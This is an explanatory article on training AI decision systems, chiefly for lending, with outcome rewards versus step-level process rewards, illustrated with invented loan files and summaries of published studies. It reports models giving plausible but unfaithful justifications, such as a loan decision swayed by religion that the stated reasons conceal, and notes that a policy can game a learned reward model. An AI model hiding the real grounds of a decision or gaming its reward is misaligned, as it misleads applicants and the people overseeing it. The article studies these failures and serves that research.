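# Human and simulated feedback as training signals for the quality of reasoning in automated decisions

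## Scoring the reasoning behind an automated decision

An automated decision system is software that makes or recommends a decision about a single case, such as whether a bank should lend, whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit, or whether a defendant should await trial at home. Many recent systems are built around a language model, which can write out reasons along with its decision. Developers train such a model with feedback by scoring many of its outputs and adjusting it so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The score may depend only on how the decision turned out, or on the reasons as well. Reasons are harder to score because they can be well written and still be false.

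### One loan application

In an invented loan application, a woman who earns €4,000 a month asks to borrow €10,000 for a year. She pays €1,200 a month on existing debts and has an eleven-year credit record with one late payment. The model reviews her file, estimates her risk of default at 8% and recommends approval. If she repays, the lender earns €1,200 in interest. If she defaults, it loses €6,000 after recoveries. The lender's expected profit is 0.92 × 1,200 − 0.08 × 6,000 = €624, so approval makes sense at 8%, as it would at any risk below one in six.

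Suppose she then loses her job and defaults. The default costs the lender €6,000, but that doesn't make the approval a bad decision, because about eight in every hundred such loans end in default and the lender still makes a profit on the hundred overall.

In a second version of the file, only her debt payments differ, at €2,400 a month. The model overlooks half of them, writes the same reasons as before and approves the loan. A careful reading would have put her risk of default at 30%. At that risk, an approval costs the lender €960 on average, even though 70% of such borrowers repay.

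| | Borrower repays | Borrower defaults | Average result for the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good reasoning (debts read correctly, risk 8%) | 92 in 100 | 8 in 100 | +€624 |
| Bad reasoning (half the debts overlooked, risk 30%) | 70 in 100 | 30 in 100 | −€960 |

A score based on repayment alone gives full marks to 70% of the careless approvals and no marks to 8% of the careful ones. If the lender made equal numbers of careless and careful approvals, 43% of its repaid loans would come from careless reasoning.

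### Why results are a poor sole signal

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, makes the same distinction between a good outcome and a good decision, in a study that includes language models sorting insurance claims. He accepts that outcomes can serve as a proxy for decision quality under strong assumptions, such as that the decision maker has the right incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities. Scoring decisions against an answer key written by experts avoids the effect of luck on outcomes, but the key is expensive to build and depends on which experts write it.

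People tend to judge decisions by their results, which psychologists call outcome bias, and some language models do something similar. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) built 256 synthetic tasks, each with two tools. The better tool had worked in 80 to 93% of past runs and the worse one in 50 to 70%. A model wrote a lesson from a run in which the better tool had failed by chance, and a fresh session of the same model then chose a tool after being given that lesson and the full log. Across eleven models, the fresh session picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. Most of the effect came from tasks whose logs did not state that failures were independent, where a recent failure might reasonably suggest a fault. The lessons were memory notes, not training updates, so the result applies to training only by analogy.

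Noise alone would be tolerable, since it averages out over enough loans, but the number needed can be large. To tell a decision rule whose loans default at 8% from one whose loans default at 10%, a lender needs roughly 3,200 loans under each rule (for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level), and it has to wait for those loans to run their course. The wait can be longer in criminal justice, where a widely used dataset of US defendants records whether each person reoffended within two years.

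The other problem is that refused applicants have no result, and more data does not fix this. Statisticians call it the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering it while advising a microlending company. When the AI system would have refused someone the human loan officers had approved, he could check its prediction against whether the borrower repaid. But when the system would have approved someone the officers had refused, there was no loan to check against. The range of possible values for the system's performance grows with the share of such applicants.

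That share can be large. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reports on a German bank that received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. The default rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 1.7%, if every refused applicant would have repaid, to 61%, if none would have. The bank turned away the people it thought riskiest, so the true rate is probably above the 4.2% seen among accepted borrowers, but the records do not show how far above.

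Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, gives an example of how missing outcomes affect comparisons between models. In a lending version of it, suppose the records cover a quarter of the population, and half of the people in them repaid. A predictor that always answers "repays" and one that always answers "defaults" are then equally accurate on these records. In the whole population, the always-repays predictor could be wrong about anywhere from 12.5% to 87.5% of people, depending on the unobserved three quarters, and no number of further records of the same kind would narrow that range. An analyst can narrow it only with an assumption from outside the data, such as a limit on how much the odds of default differ between refused applicants and similar approved ones. Fairness measures have the same weakness. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research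 in which tests on approved applicants misstated both the accuracy and the fairness of lending algorithms for applicants as a whole.

### Sound, faithful and plausible

If results are not enough, a trainer has to look at the reasoning, which should have three properties. Reasoning is *sound* when its claims are true and its steps support the conclusion, *faithful* when it describes what actually drove the decision, and *plausible* when a reader finds it convincing.

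The definitions of faithful and plausible follow *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Soundness is a separate term because an argument for an answer can be correct whether or not any model used it. Oana-Maria Camburu, quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), warns against confusing such an argument with a faithful explanation.

The properties come apart easily, even for the woman with the €1,200 of debt payments:

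- **Sound but unfaithful.** The model's note to the lender cites her long credit record and debt payments at 30% of pay. Both claims are true and both support lending. But the file also mentions her religion, and deleting that sentence turns the approval into a refusal.
- **Faithful but unsound.** The model takes her monthly pay for weekly pay, works out that debts consume about 7% of her income, approves for that reason, and writes exactly this in the note. The misreading did drive the decision, and it is still a misreading.
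- **Plausible but neither.** The note praises her savings and her well-kept mortgage. The file shows no savings and no mortgage, and the sentence about religion did the work. Anyone without the file would probably accept it.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave language models pairs of loan applications that differed in one respect. In one pair, adding a sentence about religious affiliation changed the decision of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, although the finances were identical. When it rejected the applicant, the model treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern. When it approved the applicant, it said that creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It didn't give religion as a reason in either response. A single flipped pair could be chance, but over 2,500 applications the model approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7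 percentage points more often, and where the decision flipped, it cited religion in only 12.4% of responses.

A fact-checker would find little wrong with either loan answer, since the ratio was real and a loan officer might weigh it either way. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this pragmatic distortion, meaning true statements that mislead through framing or emphasis, and distinguishes it from fabrication and omission. The paper surveys 50 benchmarks for deceptive output. All of them test for fabrication, nine test for omission, and three touch on distortion. A score built from the usual checks would therefore miss the distortion in the two loan answers.

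Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train language models pushes them towards plausibility at the expense of faithfulness. Scoring the reasoning is difficult partly because a reviewer can judge plausibility from the explanation alone but also needs the case file to judge soundness. Nobody can observe the model's decision process directly, so, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes, researchers assess faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it.

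### How a score changes a model

Training by feedback repeats a short loop:

1. The *policy*, meaning the model in training seen as a rule for producing outputs, samples several complete outputs for the same case. Researchers call these *rollouts*.
2. A person or a program gives each rollout a score, the *reward*.
3. An optimiser adjusts the model's internal numbers so that rollouts with higher rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

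Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026), in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, ran this loop on US mortgage applications with a small open model, Qwen3-4B. For each application the model writes a *reasoning trace* (step-by-step working), then a short explanation for a reader, then "Approve" or "Deny". The reward is 1 if that last word matches what the lender actually decided and 0 if it does not. Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each rollout with the others for the same application:

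A_j = r_j − r̄

Here r_j is the reward of rollout j, r̄ is the average reward of the group, and A_j is the rollout's *advantage*. Say the model produces eight rollouts and six match the lender's decision. The average is 0.75, so each matching rollout has an advantage of +0.25 and each of the other two has −0.75. The optimiser then raises the average, over the group, of

min(ρ_j A_j, clip(ρ_j, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_j)

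where ρ_j is the probability of the rollout under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The clipping takes away any gain from pushing a good rollout's probability up by more than a fraction ε in one update. A separate penalty holds the new policy close to the old.

The training, together with an earlier stage of imitation, raised accuracy against its labels from 63% to 84.5% on applications written up for experts. The labels are the lender's past decisions, which avoids the problem of missing repayment data because the lender decided every application. But it also means that the reward measures agreement with the lender, including its mistakes.

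The advantage also applies to the whole rollout. If two of the six matching rollouts overlooked half the applicant's debts, their reasoning receives the same +0.25 as the careful reasoning in the other four. Cheng and colleagues put the explanation before the decision so that a correct decision would also reinforce the words of the explanation, and they expect this to select explanations that support correct decisions. This may work to the extent that bad explanations lead to wrong decisions more often than good ones do. But a bad explanation followed by the correct decision is not penalized, and experiments on outcome-only training have measured the harm this causes.

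A reward like this one, which depends only on the final answer or its consequences, is an *outcome reward*. A *process reward* depends on the reasoning, judged either step by step or as a whole. Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, show the difference with two reasoning traces about a defendant with eleven prior charges and a new drug charge. Both traces end in "high risk", so an outcome reward would be the same for both. The trace that relies on the criminal history gets a fairness score of 0.83, while the one that counts the defendant's race as a risk factor gets 0.70.

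Because their scorer averages over the steps, it can give nearly equal scores to traces that use race differently. In another case, a trace that mentioned a racial statistic but decided on other grounds scored 0.744, while one that used race in its conclusion scored 0.745. Hall and colleagues used the scores to weight the votes of 32 traces on each case, and did not train the model that wrote the traces. The same kind of score could serve as a reward in the loop above.

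### Where a process reward comes from, and which text it scores

People are the obvious source. A loan officer can go through a trace and mark the step where half the debts disappear. No lender can pay officers to mark every rollout in a training run, however, so developers collect a limited number of human labels and train a *reward model* to predict the score a reviewer would give. In the commonest version, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, reviewers pick the better of two outputs, and the reward model learns scores r such that

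P(reviewer prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j))

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reviewer has a 73% chance of preferring an output that scores one point higher than another. An *outcome reward model* learns from labels on final answers, so its training labels don't mark errors in the reasoning, even in versions that produce a score at every word. A *process reward model* learns from a label on each step.

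A *judge* is a language model prompted to score another model's output. It needs no labeled training data and can produce labels for training other models. Hall and colleagues had a judge, GPT-4o-mini, label 255,000 reasoning steps as biased or unbiased, then trained a much smaller reward model on those labels. On a sample of 100 steps, the judge agreed with human annotators 75% of the time, compared with 88% agreement among the annotators themselves. The judge tended to flag as biased any step that mentioned a group, including steps that only repeated the file.

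*Simulated environments* give feedback by playing out the consequences of a choice or by posing cases whose correct answers the designers have set. Related automatic checks are routine in mathematics and programming. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists systems that label steps by running the code or calling a formal proof tool. Lending has no such checker for a step like "her employment is stable", but the designer of a simulated borrower sets the default risk and can look up whether a refused applicant would have repaid. In Nakayashiki's synthetic tasks, one tool was likewise better by design, so choosing the worse one counted as a bad choice even when a lucky run gave a good result. However, a reward from simulated borrowers is only as good as the designer's assumptions about how real borrowers repay.

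Any of these sources can score either the model's reasoning trace or its justification. The reasoning trace comes before the decision and is where an overlooked debt is most likely to be visible. The *justification* is the set of reasons the model gives to a reader, and it may differ from the trace. Applicants act on the justification, and US rules require lenders to give specific reasons when they deny credit.

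Cheng and colleagues trained the model's justifications in a separate second stage, with the decision-making part of the model frozen. In that stage, a note to the applicant scores 1 point if a standard readability formula puts it at eighth-grade level or below, and up to 1 more for its density of polite phrases such as "thank you" and "please". Neither term depends on the facts of the file, so a note that misstates them can score as high as an accurate one. Three mortgage professionals and 110 online participants then compared messages from the trained and untrained models, with a summary of each application in front of them, and preferred the trained model's. Their ratings measure plausibility and, because they had the summary, some of soundness. Testing whether the stated reasons drove the decision requires changing the file and running the model again.

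## What happens to reasoning when only outcomes are rewarded

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison of outcome and process feedback for a language model in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems with whole-number answers. In the outcome version, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers trained it on the ones that ended in the right number, regardless of the working. In the process version, the model learned to imitate full solutions written by people.

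The final answers were about equally accurate, with 23.5% wrong after outcome training and 22.3% after imitation. But among solutions with the right answer, annotators found at least one faulty step in 19.8% after outcome training and 11.4% after imitation. The annotators often disagreed about what counted as a fault. The rates were 7.9% and 4.8% when both had to mark a fault, and 31.7% and 18.0% when one was enough. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but the rate was higher after outcome training on either count.

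In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice on each outing, and the task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. The outcome-trained model calculated six masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and doubled the six to get the correct answer, 12.

A learned reward model closed much of the gap, even though it was trained only on final-answer labels. After every step, it predicted whether the solution would end in the right number. These predictions agreed with human labels on the steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. When Uesato and colleagues trained the policy on the reward model's scores instead of on final answers directly, the share of right answers with faulty working fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. In both cases, a reward model also picked the best of 96 solutions. They suspect that recognizing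 a bad step was easier for the reward model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to the right number. A loan decision has only two possible values, so wrong steps will often lead to the right one.

Sounder reasoning may also make it easier to tell which answers to doubt. When a reward model could set aside the 30% of problems where its confidence was lowest, errors on the rest fell to about a fifth for the imitation-trained model and a third for the outcome-trained one. A lender that passes doubtful applications to a loan officer would want the same ability.

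### Measuring whether the model uses its trace

Counting faulty steps tests whether a trace is sound, but not whether the model used it to reach its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) introduces one measure of whether the model used the trace and another of whether a reader could follow it to the answer.

*Causal Importance of Reasoning* (CIR) comes from cutting the trace short. The researchers keep only the first k tokens (words or pieces of words), make the model answer immediately, and record the probability p_k that it gives to its eventual answer. They do this for every k up to the full length T and average how far each p_k is from p_T:

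CIR = (1/T) × the sum of JS(p_k, p_T) for k = 1 to T

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For an event that either happens or doesn't,

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy. The divergence is 0 when p equals q, and 1 when one of them is 0 and the other is 1.

Suppose a four-sentence trace ends in a refused loan, and we cut it after each sentence instead of each token. The model puts the probability of refusal at 5% after each of the first two sentences, then at 95% after the third, which adds up the debts, and after the fourth. The four terms are 0.71, 0.71, 0 and 0, so CIR is 0.36. If the probability is instead 90% after each of the first three sentences and 95% after the last, the first three terms are 0.007 each and CIR is about 0.005, which means the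 trace has almost no effect on the decision.

*Sufficiency of Reasoning* (SR) measures whether a reader could recover the answer from the trace alone. The researchers delete every instance of the answer from the trace and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, with instructions to follow the steps and add nothing. They run this verifier once with the original question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

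Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of pay. One trace reads "payments of €2,400 on pay of €4,000 are 60%, above the 40% limit". The verifier can infer a refusal from this with or without the file, so SR is 1. Another trace reads "I will compare her debts with her pay and apply the limit". The verifier could infer a refusal only by looking at the file, so SR is 0.

Neither measure tests whether the steps are true. CIR can also be low even when the model uses the trace. This can happen when the deciding step comes in the first few words, because almost every cut then falls after it.

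### Forty puzzles and a judgment task

Yu and colleagues trained small models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym. This collection of automatically generated problems includes rotating a matrix, solving a small sudoku and finding a point in a triangle. A program checked only the final answer, a setup that researchers call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

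In the main results, which are for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. By the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so cutting the trace hardly changed the answer. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Tasks that started with low scores on the two measures tended to end with low scores, so training mostly failed to create useful traces where there had been none. On a logic puzzle called futoshiki, the Llama model ended up writing "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions.

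Yu and colleagues propose that the models can solve many of these tasks without writing anything down, so rewarding right answers does little to shape the trace. To test this, they trained a second set of models to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the models that wrote traces were on average 5 points less accurate than those that didn't. On the other tasks, they were 18 points more accurate.

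This fits the results on harder problems. On the most difficult level of MATH, a set of competition problems, CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. But a trace can score well on both measures and still contain faulty reasoning. The paper prints one such trace from the end of this training, for a problem about the area of a square region. The trace treats the region as a triangle, gets the corners wrong, and arrives at 4.5, which happens to be the correct area.

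Most decisions about people have no exact answer for a program to check. In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to such decisions in this respect, rating the visual quality of images. They rewarded models for scores that agreed with average human ratings, then replaced each reasoning trace with one the same model had written about a different image. In an untrained 7-billion-parameter model, this swap cut the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.60 to 0.05. After training, it cut the correlation only from 0.89 to 0.81. A trained 32-billion-parameter model relied more on its traces, and its correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.39.

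Training improved the reasoning traces but made the model depend on them less. When Li and colleagues gave the untrained 7-billion-parameter model the trained model's traces, its correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.88. However, replacing the traces with meaningless filler made little difference to any of the models, trained or not. Swapping in a wrong trace seems to show how far it can mislead a model, which isn't quite the same as showing whether the model needs a trace. For arithmetic, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that outcome training changes the distribution of final outputs but does not reshape the model's internal representations of reasoning errors.

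Li and colleagues also found that the reward could train a model to rely on the wrong cue. They added a sentence to each prompt describing the image's source as good or bad, and made it match the human ratings about 90% of the time during training. The resulting model had a correlation of 0.88 when the sentences agreed with the ratings and −0.03 when the researchers reversed them. Even the number of times a neutral sentence appeared in the prompt worked as a cue, though a weaker one. If a lender's past refusals happened to correlate with mentions of religion, rewarding a model for matching those refusals could similarly train it to use those mentions.

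### Two remedies

Yu and colleagues tried two ways to repair the traces. First, they chose eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero and had a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, write step-by-step solutions. They then trained the small model to imitate these solutions, without the final answers, before the outcome training began.

Using 64 examples instead of none raised the final CIR from about 0.05 to about 0.4 and the final SR from below 0.1 to about 0.65. With 512 examples, only SR rose further, to about 0.75. Accuracy rose from about 30% with no examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. Loan officers could write 64 worked decisions in a few days, but real applications vary more than matrix puzzles and might need more examples.

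The other remedy needs no expert traces. It adds one of the measures to the reward for each rollout:

reward = outcome reward + α × SR, or outcome reward + β × CIR

To save computation, the researchers calculated CIR at ten cuts instead of at every token. With α or β set to 1, rewarding either measure generally raised the other too, and final accuracy was about the same as with the outcome reward alone. On tasks the model could hardly do initially, the extra reward did not reliably improve accuracy because it carries no information about how to solve them.

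A model could raise SR just by copying the question into its trace. Yu and colleagues checked for this by removing paraphrases of the question before running the verifier, and SR still improved. More fundamentally, the added rewards don't check whether anything in the trace is correct. In one sample from the SR training, the model had to find the fewest swaps that would make a string of ones and zeros alternate. It calculated that each of the two possible patterns needed ten swaps, then concluded that the minimum was −1 because the two numbers were equal.

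### The case for outcome rewards

If only the answers matter, few training signals need less labeling than outcome rewards. In Uesato and colleagues' experiment, the label for a problem was between one and four tokens long, while a written solution took hundreds. Fluent prose also has no effect on a program that compares a number with an answer key, though it can sway human reviewers and model judges.

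Rewarding a model for calculations that match a reference solution doesn't guarantee coherent reasoning, either. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K. It reached 64% accuracy with these step rewards, against 54% when rewarded for the final answer. But in a small sample of 45 problems, only 22% of the traces from step-only training were logically well formed, compared with 40% after outcome training and 56% with no training. The step-trained model tended to write long traces that repeated or contradicted themselves. A mixture of nine parts step reward to one part outcome reward produced the highest share of well-formed traces, at 60%.

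There is also a theoretical reason to expect outcome rewards to improve reasoning without anyone reading it. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, assume that a sound trace leads to the right answer with probability α and an unsound one with a lower probability β (these are not the weights in the formula above). If a share p of the rollouts is sound, the average reward in a large group is pα + (1 − p)β. Subtracting this from α and from β gives the average advantages:

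- sound traces: (1 − p)(α − β)
- unsound traces: −p(α − β)

The paper also divides both by the standard deviation of the rewards, which doesn't change their signs. As long as α is greater than β, each update on average makes sound traces more likely.

Whether careful reasoning is more likely than careless reasoning to reach the rewarded outcome can depend on the case. Suppose the lender refused the loan file with €2,400 of monthly debt payments, and that careful traces end in refusal 90% of the time, while traces that overlook half the debts end in refusal 30% of the time. With equal numbers of each, the careful traces have an average advantage of +0.3 and the careless ones −0.3, as the theorem predicts. In the file with €1,200 of payments, which the lender approved, overlooking half the debts makes the applicant look even safer. If careful traces end in approval 90% of the time and careless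 ones 98%, the careful traces have an average advantage of −0.04 and the careless ones +0.04, so training favors the mistake. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail and that training may then reinforce bad reasoning.

Their evidence comes mostly from mathematics. They had a judge check the working in each solution several times, and counted a solution only if both the working and the answer were right. On problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its untrained version by this measure, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. On a benchmark with many physics problems, it showed no improvement. In their own training run, the share of right answers with sound working rose from the start, but slowly. By the time the model was answering most of the easier training problems correctly, a substantial fraction of its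 solutions still had flaws in the working.

An outcome reward can work this way only if the model already produces some sound traces for it to reinforce. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, looked at mathematics problems that small models solved less than 10% of the time before training. The models never improved on roughly half of the problems they solved at least once during training. Giving them more correct solutions to learn from didn't help. On these problems, the models had often reached the right answer through incoherent or wrong steps. The updates from their successes also had little in common with the updates from other problems, so a lucky success taught them almost nothing they could use elsewhere.

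### Whether step labels are necessary

Labeling every step is expensive and may be unnecessary. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, a learner with one total score per trace can do about as well as a learner with a score for every step. The learner with only totals searches for step scores that add up to them. If a trace with steps A and C totals 2, and a trace with steps B and C totals 1, then A must be worth one more than B, even though nobody scored either step.

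With n scored traces of H steps each, the error in the estimated value of a new policy is at most on the order of

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(N/δ) / n)

Here N is the number of scoring functions under consideration, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. C measures how well the data covers the new policy. It is the maximum, over all situations and steps, of the new policy's probability of taking the step divided by that of the policy that produced the data. Longer traces need more data, but for a fixed C the amount grows polynomially with length, not exponentially.

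For language models, the problem is that C can be very large. It can stay small when many different paths pass through the same situation, as they do in some robotics problems. But when a model writes text word by word, the situation is everything it has written so far, and two traces rarely stay identical for long. Jia and colleagues note that covering single steps then amounts to covering whole traces, which can be exponentially worse. A follow-up, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), studies learners that gather their own data. It proves another positive result, but it also constructs a two-step problem where learning from outcomes takes exponentially more data than learning from step rewards.

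Outcome labels can also replace step labels when the model can continue from any point in a trace and a program can check the result. Jia and colleagues prove that the change in the chance of success is a valid reward for a step. If 60% of continuations from just before a step reach the right answer and 30% of those from just after it do, the step scores −0.3.

None of this guarantees that the steps are true. The theorem assumes that the total is the sum of the true step scores, so the learner can detect a bad step only if it lowers the total. When the total is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a false step that still leads to the right answer doesn't lower it. The sentence about two days in a day led to the right number of masks, so the score doesn't distinguish it from a true one.

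## Human labels on reasoning steps and the models trained on them

Any reader can see that "there are 2 days in a day" is wrong, even though the solution containing it ends in the right number. A process reward model learns such judgments from steps that people have marked in a sample of traces, and can then score the remaining traces.

### Marking the steps

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected human labels on the steps of solutions to competition mathematics problems. They trained a model to write each step on its own line, which made the solutions easy to split. Labelers then marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions.

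Labelers marked a step *neutral* if it was correct, reasonable in context and easy to check, and *positive* if it also made progress towards the solution. They marked all other steps *negative*. Before starting the main phase, they had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 trial questions. They could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution. Seeing the answer sometimes helped them notice their own misunderstandings, but a loan officer marking a reasoning trace would have no equivalent answer to refer to.

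At first, labelers built each solution one step at a time, choosing each step from several alternatives. Many solutions stalled in long runs of neutral steps, which were reasonable but made little progress toward the answer. Later, labelers marked complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step. This saves labor and avoids having to decide whether steps that follow from an error are correct. For example, if a trace counts only half of an applicant's debts and then calculates her payments as 30% of her pay, it is unclear whether the second step should be marked correct.

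The criteria need adjusting outside mathematics. In *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers several subjects, a good step must be accurate, fit the steps before it and head in a sensible direction. A reader must also be able to verify it with common knowledge, a simple calculation or a quick reference check. A step that takes extensive effort to verify counts as bad. Under that rule, "her employment is stable" would be a bad step unless the file supported it, even if it were true.

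The choice of traces to label also matters. Lightman and colleagues mostly chose solutions that their current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since the reward model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In a smaller simulation, random selection needed about 2.6 times as much data as a similar method. This method requires an answer key, however. A lender could only look for traces that disagreed with its past decisions, and some of those traces would be right. Human evaluation also becomes more expensive as traces get longer, as Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*.

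### Training the scorer and combining its scores

After each step t, the process reward model outputs a score r_t between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the step is good. The label y_t is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives as

L = −Σ_t [y_t log r_t + (1 − y_t) log(1 − r_t)]

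If the model gives a step a score of 0.9, that step adds 0.11 to the loss when it is good and 2.30 when it is bad, so confident mistakes increase the loss sharply.

The developer then has to turn several step scores into one score for the trace. Take the invented loan file with €2,400 of monthly debt payments, and a careless trace with these scores:

1. "She earns €4,000 a month." (0.98)
2. "Her debt payments are €1,200 a month." (0.40)
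3. "Her payments are therefore 30% of her pay." (0.95)
4. "That is affordable, so I recommend approval." (0.95)

A careful trace gets every debt right and ends with a recommendation to refuse. Its eight steps are more detailed, so the reward model gives each one a slightly uncertain score of 0.80.

| | Product | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless trace, four steps | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
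| Careful trace, eight steps | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Only the minimum ranks the careful trace higher. The product estimates the probability that every step is correct, so it falls with every extra step that the model scores below 1. In the mean, high scores on three good steps can offset a low score on a false one. However, the minimum can rank a sound trace too low if the model wrongly gives a single correct step a low score.

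Lightman and colleagues got their best results by multiplying the step scores, counting neutral steps as good. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used the minimum score, and the fairness scorer of Hall and colleagues uses the mean. The mean looks like the riskiest choice for a loan decision, where one misread debt can decide the outcome.

A developer can use the combined score to pick the best of many traces or to weight their answers in a vote. The step scores can also serve as rewards in training, where their flaws are more likely to be exploited. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a process reward model is itself learned, so a policy can game it in ways that a programmed check would not allow.

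### What step labels gained in mathematics

Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on their labels to make a process reward model, then used it to pick one solution from a large pool for each of 500 held-out problems. The chosen solutions had the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. An outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote over the same solutions. The process reward model's lead grew as the pool got larger.

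The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the outcome reward model had been trained on different solutions, and about ten times as many. Lightman and colleagues therefore used the large process reward model in place of human labelers and trained smaller reward models on identical sets of solutions. Step labels gave better results at every dataset size. Even when the large model gave only one label per solution, its labels worked better than checking the final answer, because it could reject solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning.

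The advantage also held on 234 questions from recent science exams and mathematics contests. The process reward model picked a correct answer for 72.9% of them, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote. Lightman and colleagues think that step labels help because they mark where a solution went wrong. An outcome reward model has to learn to locate errors from labels that mark only the final answer as wrong, and on hard problems most solutions contain an error.

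All of these figures count correct answers rather than sound steps, and the experiments did not use the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) nevertheless presents the method as a way to train models directly to produce reasoning that people endorse. That is a reasonable description of the aim, but people can only endorse what they can check, and according to the announcement, nobody knew how far the results would extend beyond mathematics.

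### Labels from sampled continuations

Wang, Li and colleagues replaced the labelers with a calculation. They cut a solution after step t, had a model finish it several times, and counted how often it reached the known answer:

c_t = continuations that reach the answer / all continuations from step t

The *soft* label for the step is c_t. The *hard* label is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. With eight continuations per step, they labeled about 440,000 solutions without human marks.

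They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral-7B, with a reward after every step. Its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on grade-school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on competition problems. An outcome reward model produced smaller gains, to 81.8% and 31.3%.

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) uses binary search to find the first error with fewer continuations. The search starts in the middle of a solution. If no continuation from there reaches the correct answer, the first error is probably in the first half, and the search continues there. A 16-step solution then needs about four rounds of continuations instead of 16.

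c_t measures how promising a step is, not whether it is true. Wang, Li and colleagues define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and they accept that this adds some noise. In the loan file with €1,200 of payments, overlooking half the debts made approval more likely, so the mistake would get a higher soft label than the correct reading.

Hard labels are particularly unsuitable for decisions with two possible answers. Suppose the model that finishes the traces approves half the time, regardless of what the trace contains. The chance that at least one of eight continuations matches the lender's decision is then 1 − 0.5⁸, or 99.6%, so almost every step would be labeled good.

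The opposite error happens when the problem is difficult for the model that finishes the traces. If it has a 10% chance of succeeding from a sound step, all eight continuations fail 43% of the time, and the step is labeled bad. *Athena* (2025) treats hard labels as depending on the number of samples, the difficulty of the problem and the ability of the finishing model. *SCAN* (2025) reports that reward models trained on such synthetic labels perform significantly worse than those trained on human ones.

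A developer can instead ask a strong model to read each step and label it. To check such labels, researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

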